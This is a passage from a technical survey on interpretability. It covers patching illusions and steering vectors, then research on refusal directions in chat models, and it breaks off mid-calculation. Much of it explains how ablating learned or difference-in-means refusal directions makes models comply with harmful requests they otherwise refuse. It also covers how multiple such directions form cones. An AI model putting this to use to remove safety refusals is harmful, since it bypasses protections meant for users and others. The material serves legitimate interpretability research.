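Optimized edits, such as those Wang and Veitch made to random attention heads, may work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen. They call it an interpretability illusion because the researcher seems to have found a mechanism but has actually created one.

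They studied patching along a direction, which copies one component of an activation from one run into another and leaves the rest alone. If $x$ is the activation in the run that the researcher changes, $x'$ is the activation in the other run and $v$ is the direction, then

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,v$$

If the model uses $v$ to carry whatever differs between the two inputs, the intervention should make it behave as if it had received the other input. But the intervention can also have this effect when the model doesn't use $v$.

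### A direction through two unused neurons

The smallest example is a network with one input, three neurons and one output. Neurons 1 and 3 each copy the input, while neuron 2 is always 0. The output is 0 times neuron 1, plus 2 times neuron 2, plus 1 times neuron 3, so it always equals the input.

Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning that it changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but no input changes it. Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

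Suppose the input is 1, so the neuron activations are $(1, 0, 1)$. We patch from a run on the input 5, where the activations are $(5, 0, 5)$, only along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, which is about $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$.

1. The component along this direction is 0.71 in the first run and 3.54 in the second, a difference of 2.83.
2. Moving the activation 2.83 along the direction adds 2 to neuron 1 and 2 to neuron 2.
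3. The neurons are now at $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

| Copied from the run on 5 | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along the halfway direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2, in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch gives exactly the output for an input of 5, although neuron 3 hasn't changed. It uses the difference in neuron 1 between the runs to change neuron 2, which affects the output. Copying both neurons in full doesn't change the output, because neuron 2 is 0 in both runs. The patch works only because it moves neuron 2 to a value that no input produces.

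### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Chen and colleagues, with sentences about Mary and John. To answer "Mary", the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. Earlier researchers had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write this signal and heads in later layers that read it. They had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the two groups. That MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity are disconnected.

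They found directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. They trained one direction inside the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and a larger reduction means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

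| Patch in GPT-2 small | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, although copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect also depended on the part of the direction that does not itself change the output, as in the three-neuron network. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore not good evidence that the MLP learned to compute the signal.

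This may explain why Hase and colleagues could use ROME to change facts by editing layers where causal tracing found little sign of them. Makelov and colleagues showed that in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect.

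### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, which several of them had helped to develop. They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that don't affect the output of the next weights, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They see the effect as an ordinary feature of the geometry of representations.

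They show that neuron 3 in the toy network, which does carry the input, fails the same test. The output changes only along $(0, 2, 1)$, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching the connected part alone raises it to 1.8, which is 20% of the effect.

That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shorter length. If we stretch it to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. But the illusory direction also passes this version of the test, because its connected part lies along $(0, 2, 1)$ too. Without stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 does. Either way, the test can't identify the direction the toy network uses, so Wu and colleagues are right about that example.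 A real MLP has hundreds of connected dimensions, so the connected parts of two directions can point different ways, which could let the test tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to need an explanation. The direction in the MLP changed 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size matters because several components often share a signal, and three such components would be enough to change the answer. The reply is more convincing about the experiments on facts, where each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and might not work for others. It is less convincing about the experiment on names, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

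Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible reading of the GPT-2 result, in which the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect appears even with random weights and partly because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which has the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The disagreement between the two papers is largely about what to call the effect. For localization, it matters more that patching the direction had an effect that copying the whole MLP activation did not.

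### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) how part of an activation can have a larger effect than all of it.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let $w$ list how strongly the output responds to a small change in each entry. Patching along a direction $d$ moves the activation by $d \cdot \Delta$, and the output responds to that movement at a rate of $w \cdot d$. To first order, which means treating the rest of the network as if it responded in proportion to the change, the effect is the product of the two. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of whole-state patching:

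$$\text{effect}(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

If patching the whole state has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 1.2, the effects of the remaining directions must add up to −0.2. One direction has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the remaining directions, taken together, reduce that effect.

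In a two-dimensional example from the paper, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the full activation because patching along it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, even though the two inputs don't differ in that coordinate. Whole-state patching also includes the perpendicular component, which cancels this movement. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that the halfway direction isolates the concept better. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is a simpler form of the three-neuron illusion.

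Training can favor directions that have a larger effect than whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They intervened on the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They found 1,124 cases in which some direction could exceed that effect. The usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, produced a direction that did so in 1,096 of them. The median effect in each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of whole-state patching.

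They then trained again from the same starting points, but penalized any difference from the whole-state effect. The median distance from that effect fell to 3.0%. Changing only the objective removed almost all of the excess, so the size of a learned effect mostly reflects the training objective. Training toward a target is expected to end near it, however, and matching that effect doesn't prove that the network uses the learned direction.

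In six smaller models, the learned direction also had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations inside the network. For example, when a small Qwen model judged a movie review, copying the whole activation at one verb produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while the learned direction produced 86%. Almost all of the excess disappeared when the researchers stopped the patch from changing attention patterns in later layers. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had an effect, usually a small one, even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect at each location again removed most of the excess.

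Chance may explain a published result that seemed to show especially clearly that patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that a one-dimensional sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b, an open language model, scored 109.8% when patched at every token of a layer, where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and obtained 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes both 109.8% and 100%. The evidence from over a thousand cases is much stronger than this result.

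### Does this apply to difference-in-means directions?

The criticism applies most directly to directions that researchers train to have a large effect, including some later refusal directions. Researchers compute a difference-in-means direction from the activations alone, without optimizing it to change the output. If every pair of inputs differs along the same line in activation space, the mean difference lies on that line, and patching along it has the same first-order effect as whole-state patching.

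The measurements are mostly consistent with this. Excluding the name-completion task, where the method doesn't apply in the same way, the effects of difference-in-means directions inside the six models summed to 0.88 times the whole-state effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the released code for CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that find directions. On the ten tasks the error didn't affect, distributed alignment search exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, and the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

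Researchers may choose among difference-in-means directions by their effect, as Arditi and colleagues did. Choosing from a limited set is less likely to produce an artificial effect than training a direction, because training can adjust every entry. But since the direction was chosen for its effect, the size of that effect isn't independent evidence that the direction is the right one.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching rather than addition or ablation, and they used models without chat training, so their figures don't transfer directly to refusal. Addition can also move an activation further than patching can, because a patch along a direction is limited to the full difference between the two runs, while a researcher can scale a steering vector by any amount.

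### Steering with vectors far larger than normal

Shih and colleagues tested whether such vectors recreate an activation the model would normally have. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task followed by a question. Llama's task was to translate English into Spanish, and Qwen's was to put present-tense verbs into the past. They then scrambled the answers to the examples and tried to restore the right response by steering. They built the steering vector from the average output of selected attention heads on correct prompts.

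For comparison, they copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the scrambled one, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models. They defined the average effect of this copying on the model's preference as 1.

| Intervention on the scrambled prompt | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Copy activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
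| Copy the activation at the chosen layer only | −0.015 | 0.014 |
| Add the steering vector at its usual size | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Add the steering vector at natural size | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Add other directions of the same size as the steering vector | −0.316 to 0.085 | 0.175 to 0.665 |

In Llama, the effective steering vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on the correct and scrambled prompts. In Qwen, they were 77 times as long. Vectors scaled to the length of that difference had almost no effect. Inserting the model's own activation from the correct prompt also had almost no effect, so steering didn't work by restoring that activation.

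The directions of equal size included a random one, a steering vector for a different task, and two versions of the difference between correct and scrambled prompts. In Llama, none had nearly as strong an effect as the target vector, so the effect was specific to that direction. In Qwen, the random direction had a much weaker effect, 0.175, but the other three scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Two of those three came from the same task as the target vector, so we would expect them to have some effect. But the vector for a different task did slightly better than the target vector. The target vector's success in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that its direction represents the past tense.

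The researchers studied one task and one layer in each model and chose both for a strong steering effect. The contrast may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models. Copying the activation at one layer may also have failed because later layers could still attend to the scrambled examples at earlier tokens. Restoring the natural activation at that point wasn't enough, but the model may still represent the task elsewhere or across several tokens.

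By contrast, when the same researchers edited one bit of the state in their task with a series of moves, they changed the state the model computed from. Copying in an activation from a real run with the altered state worked as well as their constructed edit. In some tests, the copied activation came from a run that had continued differently. In the Q8 version, the model still followed the current move 80% of the time, so the edit had supplied a state to compute from rather than a ready-made answer.

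A steering vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new Q8 examples, compared with 80% for the edit. Yet at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions the researchers used for the edit. The two interventions had fairly similar effects on the answers but changed largely different parts of the activation. These measurements can't rule out that later layers turn one change into the other.

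### Controls for a claim about location

If steering along a direction changes a behavior, steering along random directions of the same length tests whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. This test isn't enough by itself, because the Qwen vector would have passed it. A stricter test uses related directions, which for a flattery direction might include politeness or agreement. If these work equally well, the effect isn't specific to flattery, even if the direction is useful for controlling the behavior.

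Whole-state patching at the same place measures how much of the behavior normally passes through it. To test whether a layer carries a signal that causes flattery, a researcher would copy the layer's whole activation from a run in which the model flatters into one in which it doesn't. If adding the direction has an effect but patching the whole activation has none, the direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses that layer for flattery. But a weak patching effect doesn't rule the layer out, because the signal may work only together with activations at other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each location together with one other part of the sentence, which rarely made much difference in their tasks.

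The edited activation also needs to stay within the range the model normally produces. The easiest thing to check is the length of the edit. Arditi and colleagues' addition test does well on this measure because it moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. But an edit of normal length can still produce an abnormal activation. In the three-neuron network, the illusory patch has a length of 2.83, half the natural difference of 5.66, yet it gives neuron 2 a value it never otherwise has. Researchers should therefore also compare the edited activation with ordinary ones along the directions that later layers respond to. Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2 and found that their patch made the MLP output a strong signal about the position of the names, when that signal is normally weak.

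These controls matter most for separable removal. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to remove a behavior might suppress it through a route the network doesn't use, leaving the network's own route in place. They haven't tested this, and doing so would require whole-state patching adapted to ablation and steering.

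## How many directions can control refusal?

Arditi and colleagues looked for the best refusal direction in each model, so their experiments couldn't show whether it was the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more directions in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found regions of activation space in which every direction they sampled had some control over refusal, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive the behavior. The existence of these directions is fairly well established, but the conclusion about mechanisms is much less certain.

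### What counts as a refusal direction

Wollschläger and colleagues define a refusal direction by two effects on the model. The first, "monotonic scaling", is that adding more of the direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. The second, "surgical ablation", is that ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it previously refused, while its behavior on harmless requests stays normal.

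Because a refusal direction is defined by its effects, researchers can search for one by training. In outline, they start from a random vector and adjust it until it has both properties, while penalizing changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. For training examples, Wollschläger and colleagues recorded what each model wrote while they added or ablated its difference-in-means direction. They then trained new directions to produce the same answers.

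They optimized every direction on the same targets, and they list as a limitation that the directions may therefore not capture fully distinct mechanisms. Trained directions can also have larger effects than the model's ordinary use of them would suggest, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's patching experiments.

### Cones of up to five dimensions

To find regions rather than single directions, the researchers trained several perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together, so that each of them and every mixture of them would control refusal. The mixtures form a concept cone:

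$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \quad \text{excluding } 0$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The coefficients can't be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction weakens refusal and could cancel the effect of the others. Keeping the basis vectors perpendicular prevents training from producing the same direction more than once.

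A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the researchers sampled 256 from each one and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But the directions in a cone don't all work equally well. In the Qwen family, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and in Gemma 2 2B effectiveness fell sharply at five dimensions.

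As the cones gained dimensions, performance held up better in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream leaves room for more distinct directions. Each activation has 1,536 entries in the smallest of the four Qwen models and 5,120 in the largest. But even 1,536 dimensions can hold 1,536 perpendicular directions, so lack of space alone can't explain why a cone weakens at four or five dimensions. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in many ways besides width.

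Turning refusal on was easier than turning it off. When the researchers added directions from the Qwen cones to the activations on harmless requests, nearly all caused refusal, even in high-dimensional cones. Counting every direction that causes refusal when added would therefore give a higher total than counting only those that also prevent refusal when ablated.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

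Five perpendicular directions may seem like five separate controls. At the point where researchers intervene, this is true in a narrow sense. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x \qquad \text{when } r \cdot v = 0$$

But the next layer computes its output from the changed activation. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and a later layer adds half of the $v$ component to the component along $r$. Normally, the component along $r$ rises to 3. If a researcher ablates $v$ first, the later layer adds nothing and the component along $r$ stays at 1. Ablating $v$ therefore reduces the final component along $r$ by two-thirds, even though the ablation doesn't directly change that component.

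Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions, and measured how strongly the model expressed the other at every layer. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Some of the new direction's effect may therefore come from its influence on the difference-in-means direction.

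They introduced a stricter requirement, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the other is expressed at any layer $\ell$ under consideration:

$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{ablate } \mu}, \lambda\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{ablate } \lambda}, \mu\big)$$

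The cosine here is the activation's component along the direction divided by the activation's length. The researchers trained directions to approximately satisfy this condition, and only over the first 90% of layers, because enforcing it near the output would constrain the model's answers too much. The effects of two "independent" directions may therefore still converge in the last few layers, and they must converge somewhere, since both directions change whether the model refuses.

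The researchers then searched for directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of every direction they had already found. Several directions met this condition and affected refusal clearly more than random directions did. Directions found later had less effect, either because each new constraint made the search harder or because the models contain only a few such directions.

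The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from removing these directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that the effect on refusal grew with each independent direction they ablated. With four or more, the effect was larger than that of ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, though each further direction added less. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't produce this improvement, so the gain doesn't come simply from removing more directions. The researchers take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal. They ran this test in one small model, using directions trained to imitate the effects of a single direction.

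### Many directions, one reader

Many directions can control a behavior even if only one component uses them. Suppose a component in a later layer controls refusal using the activation's projection onto $w = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, where the two coordinates are the components along $b_1$ and $b_2$. The network refuses if the projection is above 4. On a harmful request the activation is $(5, 5)$, so the projection is $10/\sqrt{2} \approx 7.07$ and the network refuses.

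| Direction | Rise in the reading when one unit is added | Reading after ablation on the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.71 | 3.54 |
| $b_2$ | 0.71 | 3.54 |
| $0.6b_1 + 0.8b_2$ | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| $w$ | 1.00 | 0 |
| $(b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 7.07 |

Every direction between $b_1$ and $b_2$ passes both tests. Adding enough of it takes the reading above 4, and ablating it takes the reading below 4. There is only one reader, yet these directions form a two-dimensional concept cone, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ can even be representationally independent, as long as nothing later in the network turns one into the other. The cone excludes negative coefficients because $b_1$ and $-b_2$ cancel, as the last row shows.

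This simple network also reproduces the decline with dimension. If $w$ is spread evenly over three basis vectors and the total reading stays at 7.07, ablating one leaves two-thirds of the reading, or 4.71, and the network still refuses. With five, ablating one leaves 80%. The basis vectors lie on the edges of the cone, where Wollschläger and colleagues observed that performance tends to fail first. Adding one of five basis vectors still raises the reading by 0.45 per unit, and a researcher can add more units. Ablation can't be increased this way, which would explain why turning refusal on was easier than turning it off.

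So the existence of a cone is poor evidence for several mechanisms. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues more generally that if some vector $v_0$ doesn't affect later layers, then steering with $v + v_0$ has the same first-order effect as steering with $v$, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. In the example, the difference between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is such a vector. The paper's measurements support the argument only partly. Adding a random perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted a Qwen model's next-token scores about as much as steering alone had. The added vector clearly affected later layers, even though classifiers found little difference in the style of the answers.

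The joint-removal result is harder to explain with one reader. If the difference-in-means direction were exactly $w$, ablating it would bring the reading to zero, and removing any set of other directions couldn't have a larger effect. One reader can still produce the result if the difference-in-means direction supplies less than half of the reading. Suppose that direction contributes 4.6 to a total reading of 10, and four independent directions contribute 1.8, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. Removing the first three of the four lowers the reading by 4.4, slightly less than removing the difference-in-means direction does, and removing all four lowers it by 5.4. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think refusal in Gemma 2 2B depends on more than the difference-in-means direction, but it doesn't show that separate components use the other directions.

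A single reader doesn't explain two other findings. Larger models performed better, but in the example the edges of a cone weaken at the same rate however wide the network is. Perpendicular directions also weakened each other in later layers, which can happen only if something downstream writes along those directions.

The cone results count against one version of the several-mechanisms view, in which each direction belongs to a complete mechanism that can produce the same refusals by itself. In the two-channel network described earlier, a request that triggers both channels still leads to refusal after either one is ablated. But Wollschläger and colleagues often found that ablating one direction from a cone was enough to stop refusal. The directions may instead each contribute to a total that has to reach a threshold, or matter for partly different requests.

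A direction can also control refusal without carrying much information about whether a request is harmful. At the layer and token where researchers compute a mean difference, any direction perpendicular to it has the same average component on their harmful and harmless examples. Ablating that perpendicular direction may still stop refusal by lowering a signal to which it normally contributes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, fitted cones to stored activations instead of to the model's answers. The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank steeply after the first basis direction. By three dimensions, the smallest gap among the sampled directions was close to zero in every model tested. Some decline is unavoidable because perpendicular directions share the total difference between the averages, but a steep decline suggests that the extra dimensions represent little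 of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

### Do different directions use the same parts?

Tracing a steering vector's effect through the rest of the network makes it easier to tell whether there is one reader or several. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) does this for three refusal vectors in two small models from the Gemma and Llama families. One was a difference-in-means vector, and the other two came from different kinds of training. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

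For each vector, the researchers identified a set of connections that carried at least 85% of its effect on the model's choice of tokens. When they steered with one vector but let its effect pass only through the connections found for another, most of the effect remained. Random sets of connections twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

This is good evidence that different refusal vectors can share later mechanisms. But Cheng and colleagues applied all three vectors at the same layer and didn't test cone directions or representationally independent ones, which might behave differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern across categories of refusal, whose directions differ but have much the same effect under steering.

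Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, reached the opposite conclusion about Gemma 2 9B. They removed sparse autoencoder latents associated with refusing harmful requests and, separately, latents associated with declining questions about the model itself, at three depths. The two interventions had their effects at different layers. The researchers think this favors two circuits over a single circuit with two inputs.

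The evidence is weak because each category had only 10 to 20 prompts and some of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. At the deepest layer tested, removing the latents for harmful requests also weakened the other kind of refusal. This result may fit a mixed picture, in which the two kinds of refusal have separate early detection but share some machinery near the output.

### How many directions are enough?

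Wang and colleagues ask how many directions are needed to control refusal, rather than how many exist. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress a behavior. Formally, a behavior has dimensionality $t$ if, for both addition and ablation, control improves or stays the same as the number of directions rises to $t$, and levels off after that.

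They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusal triggered by safety training, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For refusal in general contexts, they used harmless questions and compared refusing answers with cooperative ones. Each comparison produced 200 differences between activations, which they summarized in three ways:

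- K-means clustering sorts the differences into groups and averages each group. With one group, it gives the ordinary difference-in-means direction.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the differences vary most around their average.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the main directions without subtracting the average first.

Wang and colleagues tested addition on harmless questions. They tested ablation on harmful requests, with and without an instruction to refuse them, and on harmful and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

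A single direction was enough to control refusal triggered by safety training. Adding one direction induced refusal almost as well as adding several, and ablating one suppressed refusal of harmful requests, even when the prompt explicitly told the model to refuse. All three methods produced a direction that worked in Qwen, as did K-means and SVD in Llama. K-means and SVD can give very similar directions when the average difference is large, so Qwen is better evidence that clearly different directions can each be enough. It is less clear in Qwen that the effect levels off with more directions, because ablating three or more began to make the answers incoherent.

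By contrast, even five directions didn't reliably control refusal in general contexts. In Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three with K-means, and ablation had little effect in any of the four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused, but it also made the model's answers much less coherent.

This failure is less conclusive than the success with safety refusals, which showed that one direction is enough. The failure rules out only the five directions tested, and a better search might find a small set, or even one direction, that controls general refusal. The researchers also took the activations from the end of finished answers, so the directions may capture features of a written refusal rather than the decision to refuse. And they ablated the directions only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could add the same information back.

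The two papers' findings on safety refusals are compatible, because one direction can be enough to control refusal even if a model has many that would work. Each direction in an ideal five-dimensional cone works alone, so the cone doesn't imply that control takes five directions. If a behavior needed five directions at once, single directions would fail and there would be no cone of this kind.

Results differ on how much extra directions add. Wang and colleagues saw little improvement from using more than one direction for safety refusals, while Wollschläger and colleagues found that four independent directions in Gemma 2 2B together had a larger effect than the difference-in-means direction. The two experiments used different models and chose the extra directions differently. K-means, PCA and SVD summarize how activations differ between examples, so their second or third direction may have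 little to do with refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained each new direction to affect refusal. These experiments don't show whether their search would find useful extra directions in the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

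## Does removing one direction remove every kind of refusal?

Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests for other reasons. A user may ask about a picture without attaching it, ask for a prediction nobody could make, or ask what the model had for breakfast. If every refusal depends on the same direction, ablating it should affect these cases too.

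Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They sorted prompts from four benchmarks into 11 categories. Seven concern safety or content rules, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four are:

- humanizing requests, which assume that the model has a body or a personal history
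- incomplete requests, which leave out necessary information
- indeterminate requests, which have no answer anyone could establish
- unsupported requests, which need an ability the model lacks, such as listening to audio

### Eleven directions with similar effects when added

For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction between prompts the model should decline and harmless prompts. Different samples from the same category gave almost the same direction in Gemma, with average cosine similarities above 0.95.

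The directions differed much more across categories. The paper calls cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. The highest is 0.92, between hate speech and assistance with crimes. The lowest is −0.06, between incomplete requests and prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

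Two kinds of refusal can differ substantially even when their directions have a cosine of 0.5. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, so they start from roughly the same average. If two of them have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, the harmless average and the two refusal averages form an equilateral triangle. The two kinds of refusal are then as far from each other as each is from a harmless request.

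Joad and colleagues added each direction while the models responded to 200 prompts, 100 that the models should decline and 100 that were harmless. Without steering, the models refused 50% of each kind. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both kinds. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen, but the one for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and barely changed the refusal rates in Qwen.

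The researchers' conclusion that the directions act as one shared control somewhat overstates how similar they are, because refusal rates can't differ much between directions once a model refuses nearly everything. When steered more weakly with either the humanizing or the XSTest direction, Gemma refused 95% of the prompts it should decline. But it refused 38% of the harmless prompts with the humanizing direction, compared with 65% with the XSTest direction.

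The directions also changed how the models refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the humanizing direction, it cited its limits as a machine in all its refusals of harmful prompts. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its responses treated the prompt as unclear, even when its meaning was obvious. With the general safety direction, it cited harm or ethics every time. The pattern was less consistent in Llama, where even the humanizing direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

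These differences could come from the topics of the prompts rather than the reasons for refusing. To check, the researchers rewrote the prompts behind several directions, keeping the topic but changing the reason to refuse. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests for something the model can't do, the new direction produced 26 refusals out of 50 that cited the model's limits, up from 6 without steering. Four of the six kinds of rewriting shifted the style of refusal as intended, mostly by smaller amounts, so topic doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

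### What remains after ablation

Ablation gave less uniform results. In one experiment, Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction and measured how many prompts in each category the models still refused:

| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Assistance with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Safety concerns, from another benchmark | 15% | 43% | 17% |
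| Humanizing | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |

The Gemma figures are the easiest to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma refused before ablation. Ablation removed most of its safety refusals, but a third to almost half of its other refusals remained. The researchers used the same prompts for Llama and Qwen without checking that those models normally refuse them. Llama refused 11% of incomplete requests after ablation, which may mean that ablation worked well or that Llama seldom refused them before.

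A second experiment seems to contradict the first. It used a common pool of prompts that the models refused before ablation and measured the share of those refusals that ablation removed. Ablating the general safety direction removed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. In 27 of the 33 results for single-category directions, ablation removed less than 25% of refusals.

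The opposite measures don't fully explain this. In the first experiment, ablation removed 89% of Gemma's general safety refusals. In the second, the general safety direction removed only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals across all the safety categories. The two experiments probably used different directions. The second experiment also tested a direction built from other examples in the same safety dataset, which removed 96% of Gemma's safety refusals but only 25% of its other refusals. Those results are much closer to the first experiment's.

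Two directions from the same dataset can remove very different shares of the same refusals (2.5% and 96%), so a weak result may reflect the choice of examples. The low figures for single categories are therefore poor evidence that each category has its own mechanism. There is better evidence of partial removal, because one direction removed 96% of safety refusals but only 25% of the others. That gap was much smaller in Qwen (92% and 76%).

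Mixing examples from all 11 categories helped less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary also reports that a direction built this way removed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, but in the detailed results these figures come from directions built from other sets of examples. The directions that sampled every category removed 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model and the number of examples.

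The difficulty Wang and colleagues had in controlling general refusal is also consistent with partial removal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating one direction wasn't enough to stop Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters from refusing harmful requests.

### A shared core and specialized features

Joad and colleagues explain the results using sparse autoencoder latents. They propose that all kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, while a long tail of other latents is specific to a style or subject. Each category's direction would then be a different combination of core and specialized latents.

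A small calculation shows why this could make addition look uniform and ablation look partial. Let $c$ be a core direction, and let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be directions specific to two kinds of refusal. All three have length one and are perpendicular. The vectors for the two kinds are
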